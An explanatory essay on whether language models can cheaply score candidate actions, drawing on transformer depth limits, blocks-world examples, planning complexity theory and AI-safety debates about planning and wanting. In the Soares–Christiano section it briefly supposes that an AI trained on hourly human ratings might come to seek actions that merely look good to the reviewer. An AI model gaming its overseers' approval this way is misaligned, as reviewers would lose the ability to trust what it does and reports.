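# Is judging candidate actions hard for a language model, and what does the answer imply for planning?

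## The argument that judging actions should be easy

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions based on what they lead to. A common method is to list actions the system could take next (the candidate actions), score each against a criterion such as reaching a goal or maximising a quantity, and take the one that scores best. Large language models, which underlie today's chatbots and software agents, can easily list candidates and contain a great deal of knowledge about how the world works. Some people conclude that scoring the candidates should be easy for such a model, so a model with enough knowledge should be able to plan. Others reply that an action's value depends entirely on what can follow it, and that working this out may take a long search through possible futures. The answer matters to researchers who study the risks of AI, because several of their arguments concern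 systems that plan.

### How a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are made of a stack of layers. Each layer takes one list of numbers per token, updates it using information from the tokens before it, and passes the result to the next layer. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack to produce the next token. Much of the work inside a layer happens in parallel, but the layers run one after another, and designers fix the number of layers when they build the model. A single forward pass therefore has a limited number of sequential steps, usually called its serial depth, however hard the question is.

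A model can extend the limit by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a model that writes a thousand tokens before answering has run a thousand passes in sequence. Whether judging an action is easy may therefore depend on whether the model has only a single forward pass or can write at length first.

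### The premises and who holds them

The argument has no canonical statement. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows:

1. The model can predict what each candidate action leads to.
2. Given that prediction, scoring the candidate against a criterion is a short computation.
3. Taking the candidate with the best score is trivial.
4. So a model that knows enough about the world can plan.

The argument takes its starting point and much of its conclusion from *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), which describes a game-playing agent. The agent's language model receives the current state, a candidate action and the agent's current understanding of the rules. It reasons in writing, then predicts the next state and the reward in ordinary words. The paper calls this ability to predict the foundation for explicit planning, because the agent can simulate and evaluate a set of futures by asking the model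 about each possible action in turn.

The nearest source for the claim that scoring is short is a 2021 interview with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger on the podcast AXRP. Hubinger said that training might produce networks that search internally through possible actions or plans and select by some objective, partly because search is "a relatively simple procedure" and generalises well. Hubinger also pointed out that many things are easier to check than to generate. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm a factorisation is quick, but finding the factors of a very large number can be beyond any available computer.

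Neither remark fully supports the premise. "Simple" here means short to describe, and a short program can take a very long time to run. In the same interview, Hubinger said that comparing every action with all its alternatives is not an efficient use of computation. He guessed that people mostly rely on heuristics and occasionally revise them through careful search.

Choosing the best-scoring action is easy once every candidate has a score. The system in *Thoughts-as-Planning* (2026) improves a chain of reasoning by proposing K candidate edits, simulating each for H steps in a learned model of what edits do, and predicting the reward R of the final state. It then picks a* = argmax R over the K candidates, which takes K − 1 comparisons. Most of the computation goes into the H-step simulations that come before the comparisons.

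*How To Train Your World Model* (2026) implements the whole argument as a pipeline. A language model, kept fixed throughout, lists its top-ranked actions. A second model, the world model, predicts what the agent would observe after each one. The first model scores these predicted observations, and the agent takes the action whose prediction scored highest. If the world model fails to give a usable prediction for any candidate, the agent skips the scoring and takes the action originally ranked first. The world model predicts only one step ahead, so later consequences affect the choice only through the first model's score of how promising the next observation looks.

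### Four things "judging an action" can mean

Whether scoring is a short computation depends on what the score is meant to measure. A judge might check whether an action is allowed, predict its immediate result, check a complete plan, or estimate the action's value, meaning how good it is if the best possible actions follow it.

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, a set of test questions about planning, give exact definitions for all but the last. They work with problems in PDDL, the standard formal language for describing planning problems. A state s is a set of facts. An action a has preconditions pre(a), facts it adds, add(a), and facts it deletes, del(a). The action is allowed in s if pre(a) ⊆ s, that is, if all its preconditions are among the facts of the state. Its result is the new state

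s[a] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A sequence of actions is a plan if each action is allowed in the state that the previous one leaves behind, and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

A classic problem with three blocks illustrates all four judgements. Block C stands on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block is clear if nothing stands on it. A hand, which can hold one block at a time, can pick a clear block up from the table, put a held block down on the table, stack a held block on a clear one, or lift a clear block off another. *PlanBench* (2022), another test suite, also includes a version of these rules in which picking up is called "attack", putting down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and lifting off "feast". This keeps the logic the same but removes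 the familiar words that might help a model.

Checking whether an action is allowed means comparing a few preconditions with a few facts. Picking up A is not allowed, because C stands on it. The only possible first actions are lifting C off A and picking up B.

Working out an action's immediate result means deleting some facts and adding others. If the hand picks up B, it then holds B, B is no longer on the table, and C still stands on A.

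*Is this sequence a plan?* One applies the same two operations at each step and looks at the end:

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put C on the table | All three blocks on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C: the goal |

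The work of checking a sequence of actions grows in proportion to its length. A faulty sequence is just as easy to detect. For example, after "pick up B, stack B on C", the action "pick up A" fails because C is still on top of A.

Suppose an action's value depends on how few actions a plan starting with it needs to reach the goal. A plan that starts by lifting C off A needs six actions. One that starts by picking up B needs at least eight, because the hand has to put B down again before it can move C. Lifting C is therefore the better first action, but the immediate results don't show this, because neither action makes any part of the goal true. Looking one step further is misleading. "Pick up B, stack B on C" achieves half the goal but leaves eight actions to go, while "Lift C, put C down" achieves none of it but leaves only four. A judge that counted the goal facts achieved so far would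 wrongly prefer the first sequence.

The definition of action value shows where the difficulty comes from. Write d(s) for the smallest number of actions from state s to the goal. If s already meets the goal, d(s) = 0. Otherwise

d(s) = 1 + the smallest d(s[a]) over all actions a allowed in s.

Scoring an action by this rule requires first scoring the best actions available after it, and the best ones after those. Three blocks and a hand have only 22 possible states, so a table of values fits on a page. Ten blocks can stand on the table in nearly 59 million arrangements, so a table of values soon becomes impractical as blocks are added. Known shortcuts give the values for some problems but not for others. Complexity theory addresses how hard the four judgements are in general.

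The premise that scoring is short holds for permission, immediate results and complete plans, but it is in doubt for action value. The argument is appealing partly because it switches between scoring complete plans and scoring single actions. Each complete plan takes little work to check, but there are many of them. The three-block problem has 142 allowed sequences of six actions, and exactly one reaches the goal. If the candidates are single actions, there are only two, but the score has to account for everything that could follow. *ProRAC* (2025), a method in which a language model updates a description of the state action by action, is limited to the same kinds of judgment where the premise holds. It covers whether actions are executable, what they result in and whether a sequence reaches its goal, but leaves out producing plans on the ground that this usually requires systematic search.

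### Knowing outcomes and choosing well

A defender of the argument can answer that a model need not compute action values from the definition. It may have learned to estimate them, as a strong chess player sees at a glance that a position is good. Much then depends on whether knowing what actions do leads to good choices, and two studies from 2026 suggest that it does not do so automatically.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the expectation behind a family of training methods, which is that an agent should act more effectively if it predicts changes in its environment more accurately. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. They rewarded one version of the model for predicting the true next observation, another for matching a real observation from an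 unrelated moment in the training data, and a third by coin flip. The results below are for games that supply the list of allowed actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

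Training on wrong observations instead of the true ones halved the number of correct predictions but lowered the single-attempt success rate by less than three points. All the trained versions performed far better than the untrained model. Their written reasoning also compared alternatives and revised earlier conclusions more often, even in the version whose predictions had become less accurate.

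When the game did not list the allowed actions, the version that had learned from true observations did worse than the mismatched one. It failed to carry out any action at 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for the mismatched version, because what it wrote was malformed or not allowed in that state. Better knowledge of what happens next did not help the model recognize which actions were allowed. The experiment is evidence against inferring planning ability directly from knowledge, at least in a model of this size. It does not test the pipeline of proposing, predicting and scoring, since these agents chose their actions by ordinary reasoning and did not have to score a set of predictions.

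Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, studied the scoring step, though in systems that use images and no language. A latent world model predicts a list of numbers that summarises a future image, and it scores a sequence of actions by how close that list is to the one for an image of the goal. Zhang and Li took two published models, executed the sequences that their planners had considered, and compared the scores with what happened. Choosing by score beat chance, but it often missed a successful sequence that the search had already found. In a maze task the planner succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the candidate with the top score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. A wide search and frequent replanning from new observations helped make up for the weak scoring.

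This weakens the argument's last two steps. Choosing the action with the highest score is trivial, but the choice carries over any errors in the scores. We also cannot infer from a system's success that it judges actions well. Similarly, Kokel and colleagues argue for testing each component skill separately because reaching a goal does not prove that an agent can plan.

### Asking for the best action at every moment

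The idea of asking a knowledgeable system what to do came up in a discussion about AI risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had argued in a post that the ability to solve long-horizon tasks goes together with wanting things, in the behaviourist sense of steering persistently towards some outcome. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted the connection. He argued that a system might be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X or anything else. His test was to ask the same system about Y and see whether it kept pursuing the same thing as before or just applied its skill at predicting the consequences of actions.

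Another commenter answered by quoting Soares. Soares had written the passage earlier, in response to a dialogue about asking an "oracle" AI for a plan to cure cancer, so it was not a direct reply to Christiano. Soares argues that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance, and that even chess is too chaotic for an oracle to give all its moves before the game begins. A complete plan for a series of biological experiments would need a branch for every way each experiment might come out, and the number of branches would quickly become unmanageable. Even with unlimited memory, the planner would have to make sense in advance of all the surprising results that might turn up, including the new concepts they would call for.

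The reply in the thread was that nobody has to ask for the full plan. One can ask at each point which action would maximise the expected value of X, and asking repeatedly as events unfold does not seem importantly different from asking once. The same side imagined a six-month project in which a human reviewer rates each hour of an AI's actions by how well they seem to serve the long-term objective. An AI trained this way might come to want to take actions that look good to the reviewer, without having any preference about how the project ends.

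The two sides disagree less about feasibility than they appear to. Soares's earlier comment lists what one could get out of an oracle, and one entry is an oracle that receives observations in real time and gives only the next local action. Soares does not say that this would fail, but objects that such an oracle is itself the system whose goals one must get right, and that calling it an oracle only reassures people. The commenters disagreed instead about whether a system that answers such questions well must also want something.

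Under the rejoinder, nobody needs to store a branch for every contingency. But answering Christiano's question, "which action now would maximise X?", still requires estimating an action's value, which depends on the future, as it does for the first move with the three blocks. One participant similarly objected that even a vastly intelligent reasoner lacks the resources to scan and compare all outcomes, and would more likely have prepared one plan or a few. A casual chess player, commenting on Soares's earlier passage, said that playing well takes both calculation (stepping through continuations) and evaluation (recognising a good position), and that people lean on evaluation because they calculate slowly. Christiano's question presupposes a system that already answers well, and leaves open how the system finds its answers.

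### Does AlphaGo plan without its search?

Joe Carlsmith and Ben Garfinkel discussed this in an exchange. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a six-premise argument for concern about misaligned AI, and Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, wrote one of the reviews. In his reply to the review, Carlsmith said that a feedforward network (one that passes information from layer to layer without loops) could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a trip or design part of a particle collider. Garfinkel was not convinced and proposed a test case.

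AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores many continuations from the current position and comes to favour moves whose continuations go well. Without the search, the network turns a board position into a move in one forward pass. Garfinkel held that AlphaGo with the search plans, since it simulates what different moves lead to and uses the simulations to decide better. The network alone runs no such simulations. It might play as well as a person after enough training, but giving it more time to think in a given turn would not improve its decision. This is called amortised choice, meaning that the network produces an action directly from learned patterns without comparing candidates when it chooses.

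Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the bare network might already be simulating moves internally, and that with more size and training it eventually would, because a circuit that did so would be the simplest one to score highly. Garfinkel granted that this was possible on a looser conception of planning. But planning tends to take many steps in sequence, and the number of layers limits how many the network can perform. Eight layers seemed to Garfinkel far too few for any meaningful amount of planning, and it was unclear whether adding layers would push a network towards planning at all. Another commenter thought this too pessimistic, arguing that a small amount of search already yields much of the benefit, and that engineers can train a network to reproduce the results of search with a relatively modest increase in size.

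Carlsmith then tried to distinguish loose from strict planning. In the loose sense, which Carlsmith was using, a system plans if something like simulations take place inside it and its output depends on them in the right way. Carlsmith offered a test for the strict sense, in which an agent receives an input, runs its simulations, responds, and then receives the same input again. The agent plans in the strict sense if the simulations it ran the first time enable it to do better the second time.

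Garfinkel's criterion was that more thinking improves the decision at hand, whereas Carlsmith's test requires a lasting improvement in the agent, which is closer to learning. AlphaGo with its search is Garfinkel's model case of a planner, but it does not improve in this lasting way. If someone restarts the program and shows it the same position, it will search again and play no better than it did the first time. Carlsmith did discuss adjustable thinking time, but as a separate property that a planner in either sense might have or lack.

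The conclusion that a knowledgeable model can plan therefore means different things under the two definitions of planning. In the loose sense, it could be true of a single forward pass, if the model has enough layers to run the simulations and has learned to do so in training. By Garfinkel's criterion, a single pass doesn't count as planning whatever it computes, but a model that writes a chain of thought may qualify, since one can let it write for longer and see whether its choice improves. Good moves alone don't show that a model plans in either sense, because amortised choice can produce them too. Carlsmith and Garfinkel agreed that a shallow network could not do much planning in practice, but neither said how many sequential steps it takes to judge an action.

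## What complexity theory says about checking, valuing and finding plans

The number of steps needed to judge an action depends on the size of the problem. Complexity theory studies how the necessary work grows with size, and it sorts yes-or-no problems into classes by the time or memory an algorithm needs in the worst case. The most important classes for planning are P, NP and PSPACE.

A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists treat these problems as tractable. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is much harder. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program with n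 bits of memory can run for 2ⁿ steps before it repeats a state, so PSPACE may include problems that take exponential time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it is in the class and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) illustrates NP with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003, and anyone with a list of the distances could check its length. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. Similarly, a plan proves that the goal can be reached, but not that no better plan exists. Hubinger's remark that checking is often easier than generating applies to checking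 whether a plan works, not whether it is the best one.

Most hardness results for planning depend on P being smaller than NP or PSPACE. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem about whether a logical formula can be made true. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that OpenAI's new algorithm runs faster than exponential time but not in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%.

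### Checking a plan and deciding whether one exists

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a simple planning language that resembles the core of PDDL. As with the three blocks, checking a plan in this language takes work proportional to the plan's length.

Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If four actions are allowed at every step, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible ten-step sequences, although checking one takes only ten steps. With twenty steps, checking takes twice as long, but the number of sequences rises to about 1.1 trillion.

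An algorithm need not try every sequence, because many sequences lead to the same state and it can keep track of states instead. But n facts allow up to 2ⁿ states, and Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. Unless P equals PSPACE, no algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that the problem is in PSPACE. Bylander observed that a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A program might not have room to store a plan that long, but it can still find out whether one exists. To test whether state S₂ is reachable from S₁ within N steps, it tries every state as a halfway point. For each, it tests whether the first half can be done within N/2 steps, then whether the second half can. It tests each half by splitting it again in the same way. The splitting goes about n levels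 deep and each level stores a few states, so the program uses little memory, although it may run for a very long time.

Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning computations into planning problems. Each planning problem describes a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Facts record the symbol at each tape position, the machine's position and its internal state. Three actions together carry out one step of the machine, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine would accept. A general planning method would therefore predict the outcome of any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory.

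These actions are simple: each has at most two preconditions and changes at most two facts. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026) shows that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two preconditions and changes only one fact, which disproves a conjecture of Bylander's. Planning is this hard even though the planner knows the initial state and the exact effect of every action. This contradicts the conclusion that a system with enough knowledge can plan, at least if that conclusion is meant to cover all planning problems and systems with limited time.

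Planning is thought to be harder than the problems in NP because actions can delete facts. If actions only add facts, a shortest plan needs at most one step per fact, so the plan is a short proof that the goal is reachable. Bylander showed that planning is NP-complete in this case. When actions can delete facts, reaching the goal may require undoing and redoing the same work many times. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. With 64 discs that is about 18 quintillion moves, although the rules fit on a page. Checking a plan takes time proportional to its length, but the plan can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem.

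### Why exact action values are as hard as plans

Suppose we had an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the exact value of any action. For a state s and an allowed action a, it returns

r(s, a) = d(s[a]),

the smallest number of further actions needed to reach the goal after a. If the goal is out of reach after a, it returns infinity. One could then plan as follows:

1. If the goal is met, stop.
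2. Otherwise, query the oracle about every allowed action. If every score is infinite, stop, because no plan exists.
3. Take the action with the lowest score and return to step 1.

This always finds a shortest plan if there is one. By the definition of d, a state that is m actions from the goal has at least one allowed action with a score of m − 1, and none with a lower score. Taking the lowest-scored action therefore reduces the distance by one, so the goal is met after m actions. If each step has four allowed actions, finding a ten-step plan takes forty queries instead of a search through about a million sequences.

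All the difficult computation happens in the oracle. If an ordinary program could compute r in polynomial time, it could also decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists, by checking whether the initial state already meets the goal or some first action has a finite score. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so computing exact action values is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Conversely, a program that can find shortest plans can value an action by counting the steps in the shortest plan from the state it leads to. Exact judging and optimal planning are therefore nearly the same task, even for a planner that needs only the best action at each step.

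Ranking actions without giving them numbers is equally hard, even when there are only two to compare. Any planning problem with n facts can be turned into a choice between two first actions. One begins the original problem. The other starts a binary counter that always reaches the goal but takes more than 2ⁿ steps. If the original problem has a solution, its shortest solution takes fewer steps than the counter, so beginning the problem is the better action. If it has none, starting the counter is better. A judge that always chose correctly could therefore decide whether any planning problem has a solution.

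An even weaker test is whether the goal is still reachable after an action. Deciding this is also PSPACE-complete in general, and the answer may not help. In the three-block problem, every action can be undone, so the goal is always reachable. An agent that relied on this test could pick up block B and put it down again forever.

For exact action values, the premise that scoring is a short computation is therefore false in general.

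### Judging plans when results are uncertain

So far every action has had one known result. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) studies problems in which results can depend on chance. In its example, someone wants to build a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys an existing moat half the time.

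Consider the plan "dig, dig, build". After two attempts at digging, there is a moat with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability

3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

The same rules give 0.5625 for "dig, build, build" and 0.578 for "build, build, build", which is the best of the eight possible three-step sequences. This is hard to guess from the separate effects of digging and building.

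In a small problem, one can add up the possible histories by hand, but their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. Littman and colleagues considered problems described compactly, by facts and rules instead of a full list of states. They proved that deciding whether a given sequence of actions succeeds with more than a certain probability is PP-complete.

A problem is in PP (probabilistic polynomial time) if a fast program that flips coins answers "yes" more than half the time exactly when "yes" is correct. A standard example is deciding whether more than half of all true/false settings of a formula's variables make the formula true. With n variables, the answer may depend on a single setting out of 2ⁿ, so the program's advantage over a coin flip can be tiny. PP contains all of NP, so judging one fixed plan exactly can be as hard as solving any NP problem. The premise that scoring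 is short therefore fails even for complete plans. OpenAI's algorithm from October 2026 also counts exactly how many settings satisfy formulas like those in 3-SAT, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, but it still takes more than polynomial time.

Plans that contain loops, such as "repeat these actions until the light turns green", can be hard to judge even when no outcome depends on chance. A few lines of instructions can describe an exponentially long sequence of actions. Littman and colleagues showed that deciding whether such a plan works is PSPACE-complete, just like deciding whether one exists.

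In practice, an estimate of the probability is often enough. Simulating one step of chance is cheap in these problems, so one can run a plan many times and count the successes. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, says how many runs are sufficient. To come within ε of the true probability, with at most a probability δ of missing by more, one needs

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs.

For an estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence, this comes to 738 runs. The number of states makes no difference.

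Sampling needs more runs when two plans are almost equally good. By the same formula, reliably distinguishing the sand-castle plans with probabilities 0.5625 and 0.578 requires about 30,000 runs of each. Sampling can also miss rare events. A disaster with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in 738 runs, but it may matter more than all the outcomes that do.

Finding a good sequence of actions when outcomes depend on chance is harder still in the worst case. Littman and colleagues proved that, for plans about as short as the problem's description, it is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. If a plan can be any size and react to everything that happens, deciding whether a good enough one exists is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. P is provably smaller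 than EXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem in general, even if P equals NP. Exact action values would show whether a good enough plan exists, because the best first action's probability of success is the best that any plan can achieve. Therefore, no algorithm can compute exact action values in polynomial time for all problems of this kind.

### Estimating action values with a simulator

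In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) asked how well one can choose actions using a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. In the pipelines described earlier, a language model that predicts the results of actions serves a similar purpose.

In their setting, each action brings a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to:

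Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average of V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state s′. The algorithm estimates these values by looking H steps ahead:

1. For each of the k possible actions, it draws C random next states from the simulator.
2. It estimates the value of each next state by the same procedure, looking one step less far ahead.
3. It averages the estimates for each action, multiplies by γ and adds the reward.
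4. It takes the action with the highest total.

It uses a value of zero at the bottom of the tree, where no steps remain. The running time grows as (kC)^H and does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. A small sample gives little information about which next states are likely, but it can give a good estimate of their average value, much as a poll can estimate an average without reaching most people.

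The amount of computation grows exponentially with H, the number of steps ahead (the horizon). With four actions and ten steps, a world without chance has 4¹⁰ sequences to check, or about a million. With ten samples per action, the number rises to 40¹⁰, or about 10 quadrillion. The paper's guarantee requires far more. Suppose there are four actions, no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, so no state is worth more than 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the formula requires looking 79 steps ahead and taking about 57 billion samples per action at each point in the tree.

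Kearns and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the number of simulator calls, such as drawing fewer samples deeper in the tree, but they also proved that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. For example, every action in a tree of choices might lead left or right, with a reward at only one of the 2^H end points, picked at random. The simulator immediately gives the correct result of any action, but a planner with no other information has to try a large share of the end points to find the reward, which takes a number of calls proportional to 2^H. Perfect prediction of immediate results is therefore not enough for efficient planning.

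However, a planner may have information beyond what the simulator provides. Someone looking for a railway station can use maps and signs instead of trying every street. Kearns and colleagues point out that a planner with rough estimates of how good states are can use them at the bottom of the tree instead of zeros. Any error in these estimates shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back towards the present.

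A judge that is far from perfect can replace a great deal of search. With the same rewards and discount, four actions and no randomness, setting all the bottom values to zero may make them wrong by as much as 10. Reducing the effect of that error to 1 takes 22 steps of look-ahead, or about 18 trillion action sequences. If the planner's estimates of those values are accurate to within 2, it takes only 7 steps, or 16,384 sequences.

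### Why worst-case results leave room for planning

A completeness result means that any algorithm must be slow on some problems, unless the classes turn out to be equal, but those problems may not be common. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that planning programs work well in many areas despite Bylander's theorem. Bylander attributes their success to analysis and algorithms suited to particular kinds of problem. He also showed that most planning problems can be solved efficiently under certain assumptions about their distribution.

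In block stacking, for example, finding the shortest plan for any number of blocks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. But you can always reach the goal simply by moving every out-of-place block to the table, then building the towers from the bottom up. If lifting a block and setting it down count as separate actions, this takes at most four actions per block.

Such a strategy also provides an easy way to score actions. Let e(s) be the number of actions the strategy would still take from state s, which a program can find by running the strategy. The strategy's own next action always lowers e by one. An agent that always takes the action leading to the lowest e therefore lowers it by at least one each time, and must reach the goal within e(s) actions. The agent never needs the true distance d(s). Whenever a simple strategy is available, a score that takes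 little compute is enough for planning, although the plan may be longer than necessary.

Approximate values can also lead to good choices without such a strategy. Kearns and colleagues proved that if an agent always takes an action whose true value is within β of the best, its total loss is at most β/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This limit is ten times β when γ is 0.9 and a hundred times β when γ is 0.99, so an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards needs more accurate value estimates to keep the same bound. Errors that affect every candidate equally do no harm, because they leave the ranking unchanged.

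Many useful plans are short, but in general that does not make them easy to find. Trying every sequence of k actions from a set of m takes up to m^k attempts. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012) proves that planning, with plan length k as the parameter, is complete for a class called W[2]. Researchers did not expect problems complete for this class to have an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with k and moderately with everything else.

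Many planners use estimates that are easier to compute than exact values but can be wrong. A popular one, h⁺, is the length of the shortest plan in a simplified problem where actions never delete facts. Computing h⁺ is itself NP-hard, so planners often approximate it. In the three-block problem, h⁺ correctly gives 5 remaining actions after lifting C off A. After picking up B, it gives 4, although the true number is 7, because the simplified problem ignores that C can't be lifted while B is on it. An agent that trusted the estimate would start with the wrong block. If it then stacked B on C, the estimate would stay at 4 while the true distance rose to 8. Looking further ahead exposes the mistake, so planners usually combine such estimates with search.

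## How much judging fits into one forward pass

The results so far concern the total work a problem takes. A forward pass has limited serial depth, so what it can judge also depends on how much of the judging can happen in parallel.

### Why the number of layers limits sequential steps

Inside a transformer, results can move up to higher layers and across to later tokens, but not down to lower layers. A conclusion from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as text the model has written.

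Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this observation in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They measure the length of the longest computation a model can do between one piece of readable text and the next by breaking the network down into simple operations on at most two numbers and counting the operations along the longest path. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers counts as one step, because all the multiplications can happen at once. Adding up 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps, because one can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

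For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the longest path has at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

operations, where T is the number of tokens in the input. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 11,662. A longer input hardly changes the figure, and neither does a harder question.

Most of these 11,662 operations are additions inside matrix multiplications. A reasoning step in the everyday sense, such as recalling a fact or working out the result of an action, may take one or more whole layers.

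### What a fixed number of layers can compute

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal start from their earlier result that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, if it must handle inputs of every length, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length. Each gate may have any number of inputs, and some gates output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ includes sorting and multiplication but, under standard conjectures, not keeping track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements or deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

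Writing a chain of thought removes much of this limit. The same two researchers proved that transformers that write polynomially many tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems in P. Such transformers can't solve problems outside P, because a polynomial number of forward passes, each taking polynomial time, takes polynomial time in total. To show that they can solve every problem in P, the proof has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the symbol written, the machine's new internal state and the direction in which it moves. The transformer retrieves the symbol at the machine's current position from the last token that recorded a change there.

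A short chain of thought does not have the same effect, because the model stays within TC⁰ if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Even a chain of polynomial length can't give exact action values for all planning problems unless P equals PSPACE.

Merrill and Sabharwal then asked what happens if the number of layers grows slightly with the input. They proved that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough to recognise any regular language, where n is the length of the input. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can detect by reading one symbol at a time. Each symbol changes the machine's memory in a certain way, and two changes in a row amount to a single combined change. A transformer can therefore combine neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and halve the number of pieces each time. One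 version of the construction takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, so 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper's own figures, 107 and 440,000, leave out the rounding.)

Trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts. The task was to read a series of rearrangements of five objects and give the combined rearrangement at every point. The researchers trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million series, and recorded how far into a series each network kept its accuracy at 95% or more. The results fit the line

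layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8,

which gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and 313 for 24. Doubling the length took about five more layers. Making the network wider helped far less. In networks of six layers, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements.

### Judging actions when every state is on the page

The same paper has a result about networks of points that applies directly to planning. Suppose the input lists every state of a planning problem and says which states are one action apart. The goal is still reachable after an action if a path leads from the resulting state to a goal state. To check this, the transformer first marks all pairs of states at most one action apart. Two states are at most two actions apart if some halfway state is within one action of both, at most four apart if some halfway state is within two of both, and so on. Bylander's proof uses the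 same halving but tries the halfway states one after another to save memory, whereas the transformer tries them all at once.

This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n states. The three-block problem has 22 states, so 28 layers are enough. But the method needs n² tokens for the list of connections and n³ blank tokens as working space, or 11,132 tokens for three blocks. For the nearly 59 million ways to arrange ten blocks on a table, it would need only 70 layers but about 2 × 10²³ tokens. The transformer needs few sequential steps because it handles every state at once, which is impossible when there are too many states to list.

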